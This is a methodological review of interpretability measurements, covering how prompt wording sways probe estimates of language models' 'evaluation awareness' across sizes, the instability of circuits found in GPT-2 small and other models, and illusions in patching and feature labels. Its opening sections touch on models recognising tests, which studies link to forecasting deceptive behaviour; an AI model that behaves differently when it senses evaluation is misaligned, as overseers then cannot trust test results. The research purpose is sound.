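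Noël's estimates for the four Qwen2.5 models are worse than this illustration. The usual design, with one wrapper and one set of items, has the coefficient of 0.018 mentioned earlier. Adding items could raise it to at most 0.021, and adding wrappers could raise it to at most 0.541. Differences between models account for 0.8% of the total variance, and the model-by-wrapper variance is 13.4 times the model-by-item variance. If the goal is to report a single model's level instead of a ranking, the wrapper and item terms no longer cancel, and the coefficient is 0.014.

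*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses a simpler ratio for a similar purpose. It divides the variance from the pairing of model and instrument by the sum of that variance and the variance from the model. A value near 1 means the measurement describes the pairing rather than the model. On Noël's figures, the equivalent ratio for wrappers is about 0.98.

The rankings show the same thing without a statistical model. The smallest of the four models scored highest under 11 wrappers, and the largest model scored highest under 14. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree and close to 0 when they have nothing in common, was 0.066. Averaging over wrappers reduced the gap between the highest and lowest scores from the published 0.102 to 0.023.

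Like the templates, the 36 wrappers are not independent samples, because each framing appears in six of them, so the effective sample size is smaller than 36. Treating the wrappers as independent gives a coefficient of 0.629 for the whole experiment, whereas an analysis that accounts for the six-by-six design gives 0.257.

Noël estimates that a reliable comparison needs about nine wrappers if the real differences between models are as large as the published scores imply. With the much smaller differences that Noël measured, no number of wrappers would reach 0.80 on these 400 prompts, since the limit is 0.541. A separate calculation that distinguishes the two sides of the contrast gives a requirement of 56 evaluation framings, so nine is best read as a minimum.

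### Choices that papers leave out

To reproduce a published score, Noël also had to make choices about the procedure that the published descriptions did not specify: which layers to include in the maximum, whether to drop blank tokens and the start-of-text marker, whether to shorten long prompts, and which characters to use for line breaks. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fit the descriptions and added them to the analysis as another source of variance. Differences among these versions accounted for 27.5% of the total variance, more than any other component.

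During the project, a file conversion made a seemingly trivial change to the line-ending characters. This changed how the models divided the text into tokens, and the sign of a main result flipped.

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. They ran GPT-OSS-20B on the same questions with three chat templates, and the default gave substantially higher scores than the other two. They suggest that the model's developers had optimised the default template. That would make it the natural choice, but a study that used another template would have reported lower evaluation awareness.

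Unlike the wording of a prompt, these choices are easy to fix once someone notices them. The coefficient for this larger analysis is 0.526 if Noël keeps the implementation constant and generalises only over wrappers and items. Generalising over implementations as well reduces it to 0.041. Two groups can avoid most of this loss by sharing their code, but that does not make any of the 12 versions the correct one.

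### Does evaluation awareness grow with model size?

Noël's experiment began with a disagreement between two studies. Chaudhary and colleagues tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness increases with size as a power law. They proposed using this law to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models, with more sizes from the same family, and found no such law.

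| Family in Manek's study | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Highest AUROC, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.873, 0.694 |

The Gemma scores fall as the models get larger, while the Qwen scores go up and down. Manek's explanation is that Chaudhary and colleagues tested only one or two sizes for most families, which would hide changes within a family. They also left Qwen out of their main analysis, because its scores did not follow the trend and earlier reports suggested that Qwen models had been trained on some benchmarks.

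Noël attributes the difference in sign to wording, since both published correlations lie within the range that the 36 wrappers produce, but this is weak evidence because that range covers almost every possible correlation. The two studies also seem to have used the same wording. Both built their directions from a synthetic contrast set of 203 entries that they trace to the same earlier work, and scored them on the same 400 prompts. One entry in the contrast set reads "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", with the answers yes and no. Different wrappers therefore can't explain why these two studies disagree. The choice of models is a more likely reason. Noël partly acknowledges this, noting that the studies share only the Gemma and Llama families, and in different generations. Unstated differences in procedure could also contribute.

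The experiment supports a different criticism of both studies. Each reports a trend for a single contrast set, and another set could have produced a different trend in the same models.

Noël also reanalysed the two groups' released data. Taking the best of many layers produces a score above zero even by chance, and larger models usually have more layers, so this procedure alone could make scores rise with model size. Subtracting the expected chance score lowered Chaudhary and colleagues' correlation with size only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël did not attempt a stricter comparison with directions that carry no information about testing, which would have required running 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

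Two of the released score files have layers and items in the opposite order from the rest. Reading them as released reproduces the published figure, but switching their order to match the other files reverses the sign of the relationship with size. Noël does not say which of the two studies this affects, and had contacted both groups without taking a position on which order they intended.

Manek's main finding held up less well. The layer with the highest AUROC moved from the end of the network in small models to the beginning in large ones, for example from 97% of the way through Qwen 2.5 3B to 2% of the way through the 14B version. But AUROC changes little from layer to layer near its peak, so a slightly different set of scoring prompts can move the best layer a long way. When Noël resampled the prompts, the best layer ranged across 26% of the layers in the median model and up to 83% in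 one. Manek's shift is larger than either figure, and Chaudhary and colleagues also found an early peak, at the second layer of Qwen 2.5 32B. The peak may really move with model size, though a single best layer per model is too unstable to establish this.

The reanalysis also weakens the case for leaving out Qwen. Noël argues that if small Qwen models scored high because they had seen the benchmark, they should score high with any wrapper. But small models beat large ones with exactly 18 of the 36 wrappers. An unusual pattern with one contrast set is therefore not a good reason to suspect contamination, though this result doesn't rule it out.

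### Objections to the experiment

Noël designed the 36 wrappers instead of sampling them from prompts that researchers write. Unusually diverse framings would exaggerate the variance between wrappers, and the coefficients depend directly on that variance. Noël replies that the published correlations fall inside the range of the experiment, so the wrappers cover current practice without going beyond it. This is a poor defence because the range is so wide. The published contrast sets also pair short questions with answer letters, whereas the wrappers put a paragraph around a task. Noël concedes that the size of the wrapper component is a property of this design. A few plausible counterexamples are enough to show that wording *can* reverse the trend, so that finding does not depend on representative sampling.

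The framings may also differ in more than wording. "An agent partway through a task" and "a private everyday chat" describe different situations, and a model could represent both accurately and still have a different direction for each. All three deployment framings that Noël prints also include a denial that anyone is grading or scoring the exchange, so words about testing appear on the deployment side too. Part of the disagreement between directions may therefore reflect differences in meaning, and the experiment probably overstates how much a direction would change if only the wording did. Researchers who compare models still face the problem, because each framing is a reasonable example of ordinary use.

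Some psychologists would choose wrappers to rule out other explanations rather than to be representative. Simonsohn (2025) argues for choosing stimuli this way in *Stimulus Plots*, adding that five to ten can be enough and that researchers should show the result for each one. In one of Simonsohn's examples, a study compared intentional and unintentional acts across 20 pairs of stories and reported a clear average difference, but only 11 of the pairs showed a significant difference on their own. The largest difference came from a story about a man who cut himself, where participants may have wanted to help him rather than punish him. Here too, looking at individual wrappers reveals that the private-chat framing never gives a clearly positive trend, which an average or a variance component would hide. Noël's first recommendation is likewise to report the score for every wrapper.

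The small number of models is a more serious limitation. Four models leave three degrees of freedom for estimating how much models differ, and Noël gives no interval for the coefficient of 0.018. Such an interval can be wide. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured the safety of five models across four benchmarks and four scaffolds (software that organises a model's work), and estimated a coefficient of 0.251 with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

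To address this limitation, Noël repeated the experiment on two more model families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and another developer's OLMo-2. The coefficients below are for one wrapper and differ slightly from those in the main analysis because they follow a different convention.

| Family | Sizes | Range of correlations | Positive | Variance from the model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
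| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

The main pattern holds in all three families. Both signs occur, wrappers favour particular models more than items do, and a single wrapper falls far short of 0.80. But the coefficient varies by a factor of about 20, so 0.018 should not be treated as a general figure. The estimated number of wrappers a study needs varies less. The earlier estimate was nine, and the OLMo-2 data give ten without relying on the same assumption.

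The OLMo-2 row also weakens the claim that the trend depends on the prompt rather than the model. Larger OLMo-2 models score higher with five in six wrappers, which suggests a real tendency in that family. A researcher who used only one wrapper would still have had a one-in-six chance of reporting the opposite.

The paper is a single-author preprint, and Noël used an AI research agent throughout the analysis. The code and results are public, and Noël discloses mistakes made along the way. Noël changed one test's threshold after seeing the data, which reversed the verdict, and later restored the original criterion. Noël also withdrew a recommendation to exclude the first and last layers after it failed a test on new wrappers. This openness makes the results easier to check, but it does not replace having another group repeat the experiment with its own framings.

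Prompts do not always matter this much. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) applied the same theory to language models that rate observations, using three kinds of prompt, and reports that the prompts and their interactions with the models contributed little variance compared with other sources. However, that study examined how reliably the ratings distinguish between the things being rated, whereas Noël examined how reliably a score distinguishes between models. It also analysed the models' answers, not their activations. A small effect of wording in one of these settings is therefore weak evidence of a small effect in the other, and researchers comparing models by their activations have to measure the effect for their own comparison.

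## Circuits found on one prompt template

Researchers often look for a circuit using prompts generated from only one template or a few. The best-studied case is indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues described a circuit for this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), and later studies have tested how far it holds on other prompts.

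### How researchers find a circuit

Circuit discovery treats the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads, and an edge connects one component to a later one that uses its output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, by the count that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) use in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. A typical search has six steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts. The clean prompt calls for the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt changes as little as possible to remove the reason for it. In the example, changing the second "John" to "Susan" leaves no repeated name, so the model has no reason to prefer Mary to John.
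2. Choose a number that measures the behaviour. For IOI this is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".
3. Patch each edge. Run the model on the clean prompt, but replace what passes along one edge with its value from the corrupted prompt. The change in the logit difference is that edge's score for that prompt.
4. Average each edge's scores over all the prompts.
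5. Keep the edges with the largest averages, ignoring the sign, and prune any that are left without a connection at one end.
6. Test the circuit. Hold everything outside it at corrupted or average activations, and divide the circuit's effect by the full model's. This ratio is the faithfulness, and 1 is ideal.

Exact patching takes two runs of the model for each edge on each prompt, or about 65 million runs for GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts. Most researchers therefore estimate the scores from gradients, which measure how a small change in an activation would affect the output. One common method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the clean prompt.

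Kevin Wang and colleagues worked more by hand, and replaced activations outside the circuit with averages. They concluded that the circuit carries out a three-step algorithm:

1. Find all the names in the text (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Two kinds of attention heads, duplicate token heads and induction heads, detect in different ways that the second "John" repeats an earlier name. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer attention away from John in the name mover heads, which then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

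The template affects nearly every step of the search. An edge that matters only for other sentence patterns gets a low score and drops out, and the test in step 6 normally uses the same template, so it can't detect the loss.

### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote prompts that the three-step algorithm can't solve. Their DoubleIO prompts repeat both names by inserting "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so removing every repeated name leaves no name to output. The TripleIO prompts add another sentence, "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary appears three times and John twice.

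They ran the full model and the original circuit on 200 prompts of each kind.

| Prompts | Circuit's logit difference | Model's logit difference | Faithfulness (circuit divided by model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.12 | 3.48 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.72 | 2.12 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 3.17 | 1.23 | 2.586 |

The model gets worse as the prompt repeats Mary's name more often, although it still prefers "Mary" to "John" about 89% of the time on DoubleIO. The circuit does nearly as well as before, and on TripleIO its logit difference is more than twice the model's. An explanation of the model shouldn't outperform the model, so the circuit's high scores are a sign that something is wrong.

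Nainani and colleagues traced the problem to the way researchers test a circuit. In the original prompts, only John's name recurs, so the search kept the paths that run from the second "John" to the duplicate token heads. It dropped the corresponding paths from other words because they had little effect on those prompts. On a DoubleIO prompt, the test therefore blocks the paths from the second "Mary". The duplicate token heads receive information about only one repeated name, which is always the wrong answer, and the rest of the circuit suppresses that name.

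The attention patterns support this account. In the full model, one S-inhibition head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the second occurrence of the subject's name. It is an artefact of the ablation, and testing more of the original IOI prompts would not have exposed it, because none of them repeats the indirect object's name.

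They then looked for circuits that do explain the model on the new prompts. Restoring the paths from the second "Mary" added 10 edges to the original 110, and restoring those from the third added another 10 for the TripleIO circuit. Both new circuits contain the same 26 heads as the original. They share 92% and 85% of their edges with it, and their faithfulness is 0.77 and 0.79.

The edge percentages partly reflect the method, which makes them weaker evidence that the circuit generalises. The researchers started from the old circuit and added paths to it, so every old edge was there from the beginning. The overlap in heads is better evidence, because when the researchers searched the whole model again by patching, the same heads had the largest effects and no new head stood out.

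The original description of the heads was largely right for these prompts, but its account of the algorithm they carry out was too simple. When both names are repeated, the model has to suppress one of them, and the rule "remove any repeated name" doesn't determine which. The choice seems to depend partly on word order, because both the model and the new circuit do better when Mary's name comes first. One early head attends mostly to whichever name came first and may be the source of this preference.

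### Resampled and reworded prompts

Nainani and colleagues tested one circuit on two new kinds of prompt. Méloux and colleagues repeated the whole circuit search many times, using three tasks and three small models. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement (choosing a singular or plural verb), and Greater-Than, in which the model should complete a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" with a number above 45.

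The resampling experiment used 100 new datasets drawn from the original prompts with replacement, so each dataset repeated some prompts and left out others. Another experiment used paraphrases of the prompts. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits, measured by the Jaccard index of their edges. Karne used the same index for features.

| Task | Model | Resampled prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
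|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | not tested |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | not tested |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | not tested |

Two searches on the same pool of prompts often gave circuits that shared less than half their edges, even when the wording did not change. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable, and only one of the eight combinations reaches it under resampling.

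Paraphrasing changed the circuits less than resampling did, which is surprising, but the two sets of results may not be comparable. On IOI, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B gave a different answer from the full model 66% of the time in the resampling experiment and 16% in the paraphrasing one. A gap that large suggests that the experiments differed in more than their prompts. The figures are still a reason to doubt that paraphrasing always has a drastic effect.

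Some of the instability comes from the gradient estimates. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching scores for GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was typically about half the mean. With the simplest gradient method, it often exceeded the mean. The choice of settings also matters. When they varied several settings at once for Greater-Than, their searches selected 464 different edges, but only a handful appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

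*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces part of the noise to EAP-IG's formula. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by its average gradient, even if the activation changes most where the gradient is zero. The paper's alternative, CEAP, multiplies the change in each small step by the gradient in that step and adds up the results.

A simplified version of their counterexample shows the difference. Suppose an activation changes by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, while the gradient is 1, then 0, then 1. Its true effect on the output is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or about 0.67, and CEAP gives it the same score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change (5/3) by the average gradient (2/3) and gives it about 1.11. Both methods correctly score a second activation, which changes steadily by a total of 3 with a constant gradient of 1/3, at 1, so EAP-IG ranks the first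 activation higher even though it has less effect.

For each task, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000. CEAP's circuits overlapped across these sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. The improvement is mainly in reproducibility, since CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful.

### Separate circuits for separate templates

A better estimate of a circuit can't remove differences that exist in the model. To look for these differences, Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over a dataset. They used 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts from 30 templates, such as "The teacher next to the parents" and "The teachers that the parent", and compared every pair of circuits.

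In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two clear groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues also report template-dependent circuits for IOI and Greater-Than, and in a second model, Pythia-160M.

The agreement result contrasts sharply with the 1.00 in the table above, which is for the same model and broad task. Méloux and colleagues used one simple form of prompt in all their resampled datasets. A circuit can therefore be perfectly stable under resampling and still have almost nothing in common with the circuit for another sentence pattern.

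Wu and colleagues argue from the template results that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task. People can express a task in more ways than researchers can test, and the model might use other components for any untested template. Intervening on a known circuit could then have unpredictable effects when the wording is new, which matters for proposals to use circuits to control behaviour such as refusal.

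The argument that no finite set of templates is enough depends on how quickly new circuits appear as researchers add templates. In GPT-2 small, 30 agreement templates fell into two main groups by circuit. If the next 300 fell into the same two groups, two circuits would give a nearly complete description, however many templates people could write. If new groups kept appearing, the argument would be much stronger. The current evidence shows only that one template isn't enough.

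The templates also differ in more than style. In "The teacher next to the parents", the verb must agree with the first noun, while in "The teachers that the parent", the next verb must agree with the second. A model that uses different components for these may be solving different problems rather than solving one problem redundantly. Wu and colleagues count them as one task because a person could apply the same rule to all of them. They also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use a given circuit. That would avoid the disagreement, but a circuit would then generalise across its task by definition, and researchers would still have to find out which prompts belong to the task.

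Wu and colleagues also tested whether sparse training, which forces most of a model's weights to zero, makes models use one circuit for all templates. Earlier research had found that such models have smaller circuits. The researchers tested existing models for Python code on two tasks, closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark and distinguishing what follows "else" from what follows "elif". Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's edges.

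| Model | Overlap across templates, quotation marks | Overlap across templates, else/elif |
|---|---|---|
| Two dense models | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.42 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Among the sparse models, overlap between templates rises as the number of weights falls. But overlap between the two tasks also rises, by an amount similar to the rise for quotation marks. A model with fewer weights may have to reuse the same components for more purposes, which would raise every overlap without merging any circuits. The sparse models also don't clearly beat the dense ones.

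Wu and colleagues describe these overlaps as low, but they are far above chance. Two random sets, each with 5.2% of the edges, would overlap by about 0.03 on average. The "different circuits" for these tasks still share a sizeable core.

### Reconciling the two results

Nainani and colleagues found the same heads in use on every kind of prompt, while Wu and colleagues found circuits with almost no edges in common. Several differences between the studies can explain this.

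The measured overlap between two circuits depends on whether nodes or edges are compared. Suppose one circuit connects head A to C and head B to D, while another connects A to D and B to C. The two circuits share all their nodes but none of their edges. Nainani and colleagues report both measures, but their 100% overlap figure is for nodes. Wu and colleagues compare only edges.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that the choice of prompt matters. Its method traces a separate circuit for each prompt, and each edge represents a component writing along a particular direction that a later head reads. When models were given the indirect object identification (IOI) task in four languages, they reused components across languages, but what passed between the components was often specific to one language.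 The circuits would therefore look more alike across languages when compared by their nodes than by these edges.

Within English, their IOI circuits also form distinct clusters. In GPT-2 small, the clusters depend mainly on which name comes first, and the heads receive different signals in each cluster. This fits Nainani and colleagues' finding that name order affects performance. In Pythia-160M, the clusters depend on smaller changes in wording. Different models can be sensitive to different features of a template, so prompts that cover the important variation for one model may miss it for another.

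The circuit found for a dataset can also differ from the circuits the model uses on single prompts. Suppose that half the prompts use one set of edges and half use another. Averaging the edge scores over all the prompts gives a circuit with the strongest edges from both sets. Every new dataset with the same mixture will give roughly the same combined circuit, even though the model may never use all of it on any one prompt. Nainani and colleagues and Kevin Wang and colleagues both work with averages over a dataset, which tend to hide such a division.

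The size of the change also matters. DoubleIO adds only one short sentence to a familiar template, while the agreement templates differ in grammatical structure. A model could plausibly process the first kind of change as a variation on the same problem and the second as a new problem. No study appears to have applied both kinds of change to the same task with the same method, so it isn't clear how much each explanation contributes.

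The procedure for comparing circuits can also create or remove an overlap. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) studied models that predict the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. It compared a dense model with a sparse one by listing the ten most-used attention heads in each circuit. The lists had an average overlap of 0.666, which suggests a shared mechanism.

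However, many heads had the same score, and the program broke these ties by the heads' position in the model. It did this the same way for both models, which made the lists look alike. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores were unchanged. Groups of connections overlapped by 0.163, close to the 0.155 from a random baseline.

A high overlap can be uninformative for the same reason. In one test, two extractions from a single model overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, while random sets of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77. Sheng and Fu therefore recommend reporting the type of circuit, the threshold, the rule for ties and a random baseline with any claim of overlap. Their study concerns different models, but the problem also applies to different templates.

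The heads in the IOI study do well on this test. Two random sets of 26 out of 144 heads would have an expected overlap of roughly 0.1, so finding the same 26 twice is very unlikely to happen by chance.

### Patching a direction the model does not use

S2 hacking is an effect of the intervention that the model doesn't normally produce. Patching a single direction within a component, instead of the whole component, can cause a similar problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this problem with examples from IOI and factual recall.

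Suppose an activation has two relevant axes. The first is 1 when John is named first and −1 when Mary is, but it is disconnected, meaning that no later component reads it. The second is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every ordinary prompt, although later components do read it and changing it would change the answer. The model therefore uses neither axis to solve the task.

A researcher now searches for a direction that changes the answer when she patches it from one prompt to another. The search finds the diagonal between the two axes, (1, 1)/√2. The patch proceeds as follows:

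1. The prompt under study has the activation (1, 0), which projects onto the diagonal at 1/√2.
2. The other prompt has the activation (−1, 0), which projects at −1/√2.
3. To replace the first projection with the second, the patch moves the activation by −√2 along the diagonal, which is a change of (−1, −1).
4. The new activation is (0, −1).

The answer changes because the second axis has moved from 0 to −1. The researcher has activated a normally inactive pathway by using a record of name order that the model itself doesn't read. The resulting activation doesn't occur on any ordinary prompt, even though it looks as if she has found where the model stores name order and changed its value.

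She can detect this by patching each axis separately. Neither patch has any effect, because no later component reads the first axis and the second is 0 on both prompts. If the model used a direction, patching only the part that later components read should produce the effect. Makelov and colleagues also show a case in the IOI task where patching a direction seems to work for the right reason, so the problem doesn't discredit the whole method.

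A small prompt set makes this problem worse. The search needs a direction that differs between the two kinds of prompt, and each activation in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers. With only 20 prompts, some direction will almost always separate any two groups, if only because of the particular names and objects in them. The search can therefore succeed even on a component that doesn't record name order. Testing on new prompts would expose a direction that fits by chance, but not the one in the example, because its first axis tracks name order on every prompt.

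### Averages that hide opposite effects

A circuit with good average faithfulness can be very unfaithful on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues call this sample-wise variance and argue that it is largely benign. They measure unfaithfulness as the distance of faithfulness from 1. In GPT-2 small, unfaithfulness was about 20 for one agreement prompt but low for most prompts from the same template. Unfaithfulness can also rise as the circuit grows. For the same prompt, a circuit of 31 edges scored 0.267, and some larger circuits scored around 80.

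Very high unfaithfulness scores come mostly from dividing by the model's effect. Suppose the model's effect on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21. The faithfulness is 21 and the unfaithfulness is 20, but the gap between the two effects is only 0.2. If the model's effect were 0.8 and the circuit's 0.6, the gap would be the same, but the unfaithfulness would be only 0.25. In the data, very high scores usually occur where the model's effect is close to zero, and the gap tends to be smaller on those prompts.

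Division is only part of the explanation, because on prompts with a weak effect the scores are also spread more evenly over the edges, so a circuit of a fixed size includes a smaller share of the total. Still, the analysis gives good reason not to treat an extreme ratio on one prompt as a failure of the circuit.

To prevent such prompts from dominating, Wu and colleagues recommend dividing the circuit's total effect over all prompts by the model's total effect. This solves the problem of small denominators but allows opposite errors to cancel, as in this invented example:

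| Prompt | Model's effect | Circuit's effect | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The total is ideal, yet the circuit is wrong on both prompts and favours the wrong answer on the second.

Wu and colleagues found that applying one prompt's circuit to another prompt can reverse which verb form is more likely. They applied the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" to "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct verb form a probability 0.120 higher than the wrong form, and the prompt's own circuit gave it a probability 0.072 higher. With the first prompt's circuit, the difference was −0.224, so the wrong form was more likely. The two circuits had only 12.6% of their edges in common. Because this is a single pair of prompts, it shows that a reversal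 is possible but not how often one occurs.

Cancellation can also affect the search. If an edge raises the logit difference by 1 on one template and lowers it by 1 on another, its average score is zero and step 5 removes it, although it matters on both. The spread Méloux and colleagues measured gives a rough idea of the risk. If an edge's scores were normally distributed, they would have the opposite sign from their mean on about 2% of prompts with a standard deviation of half the mean, and on about 16% with one equal to the mean. A mixture of templates could produce many more reversals, because the opposite scores would be concentrated in particular templates. Averaging the scores separately for each template would reveal them.

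## Feature labels written from a few examples

The label of a sparse autoencoder feature also depends on a small set of texts, though researchers don't write these texts themselves. According to *DECODE* (2026), an autoencoder typically learns 16,384 to 262,144 features, far more than people can examine by hand. A language model therefore writes each label after reading a few of the texts on which the feature is most active. Researchers then treat the label, such as "musical instruments", as the feature's meaning in any text.

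### How a feature gets its label

Bills and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2023 for neurons, the individual units of a network. For features, it usually has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large corpus and record where each feature fires, which means that its activation is above zero.
2. Cut out a short passage around each of the strongest activations and keep a handful.
3. Show these passages to a language model, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for a phrase that describes them.
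4. Publish the phrase in a directory such as Neuronpedia, where other researchers can look it up.

The version of automated labelling that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, it shows 40 passages of 32 tokens to Llama 3.1 70B. The estimated cost is $200 per million features. The resulting description is normally 10 to 20 tokens long, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

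Each step discards information. The first limits the evidence to one corpus, and if that corpus is mostly English, the label will describe what the feature does in English. Some features may never fire on that corpus. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the 131,000 features in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B never fired on their web text. Only 1% never fired on the Pile, which is closer to the autoencoder's training data.

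The second step discards weak activations, which may occur on quite different texts from the strong ones. It also discards context, and Paulo and colleagues expect 32-token passages to work badly for features that depend on longer stretches of text.

In the third step, the labelling model receives only texts on which the feature fired, so it has no evidence about whether other texts that fit its description would also activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of labels that were too broad. Neuronpedia labelled one feature as web development instructions, but texts written from that label did not activate it. The feature responds to a much narrower subject, the Dart programming language. Another label, "third-person singular verbs", was for a feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both labels fit the top examples, since Dart code can be part of web development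 and "hates" is a third-person singular verb.

After the fourth step, researchers may use the phrase without checking the texts behind it, although Neuronpedia shows activating examples next to its labels. Some studies are careful, such as *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which uses Neuronpedia's descriptions only to check its own labels.

### One neuron, three apparent concepts

Researchers described neurons by their top examples before language models could write the descriptions. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much these descriptions can depend on the corpus. They studied the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, and represented each sentence by the activation of a special token at its start. They then ranked the sentences in four datasets by how strongly each one activated a given neuron. The table shows their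 results for neuron 221 in three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Sentences | What the top examples have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | They describe historical events and begin with a date |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character takes out an object, such as a business card |

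The third description is based on the three sentences that the paper prints, since Bolukbasi and colleagues do not name a concept for the novels. The fourth dataset contained 203,736 randomly sampled Wikipedia sentences. Researchers who each used only one of these datasets could have confidently published different labels.

To test how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of the sets from random directions in activation space, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. The result for random directions is the most damaging, because a random direction isn't expected to represent anything in particular. An obvious theme in a neuron's top examples is therefore no evidence that the model uses the neuron for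 that theme or for anything else.

Across the four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes:

- The datasets cover different kinds of language. Their sentences form separate clusters in BERT's activation space, and a linear classifier could tell which dataset a sentence came from with high accuracy.
- BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences that lie furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours, and they resemble each other even if the direction has no meaning.
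- Annotators see patterns that may not be there. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set, and another found 1.6.

A map can illustrate the first two causes. The northernmost villages in Italy are in the Alps, while those in the Netherlands are near the sea. Someone who studied only Italy might conclude that "north" means mountains. The northernmost villages in each country have a lot in common because they are close together, but the direction "north" doesn't measure those shared traits.

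Top examples can also be unusual texts. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences most distant from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted without these outliers.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found some directions with a more general meaning. They checked whether words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation increased. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single dataset, but of only 1.9% in all four. If the datasets were independent, about 0.5% would show the pattern in all four, so a few of these relationships probably reflect the model rather than the dataset.

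### Changing the texts behind a feature's score

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so sparse autoencoder features may suffer less from this illusion. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the choice of texts still matters. The study measured how well labels score when one part of the procedure changes at a time, using about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

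One of their four scores is detection, in which a language model uses the label to predict which texts make the feature fire. The table gives this score's reliability, which works like the generalizability coefficient (1 is perfect).

| What changes | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| The random draw of activating examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| The model that writes the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
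| The wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

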